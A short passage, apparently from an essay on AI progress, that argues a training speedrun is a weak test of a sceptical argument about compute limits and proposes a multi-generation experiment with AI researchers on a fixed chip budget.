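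The speedrun fixes only the chips used for the final run, so it doesn't limit how many experiments contestants can do. They also pretrain a very small model and use no RL. A closer test of the sceptical argument would give AI models working as researchers a fixed number of chips for everything, including their own thinking, their experiments and the RL runs that produce their successors. It would need to run for several generations of models to show whether each took less time to develop than the last.
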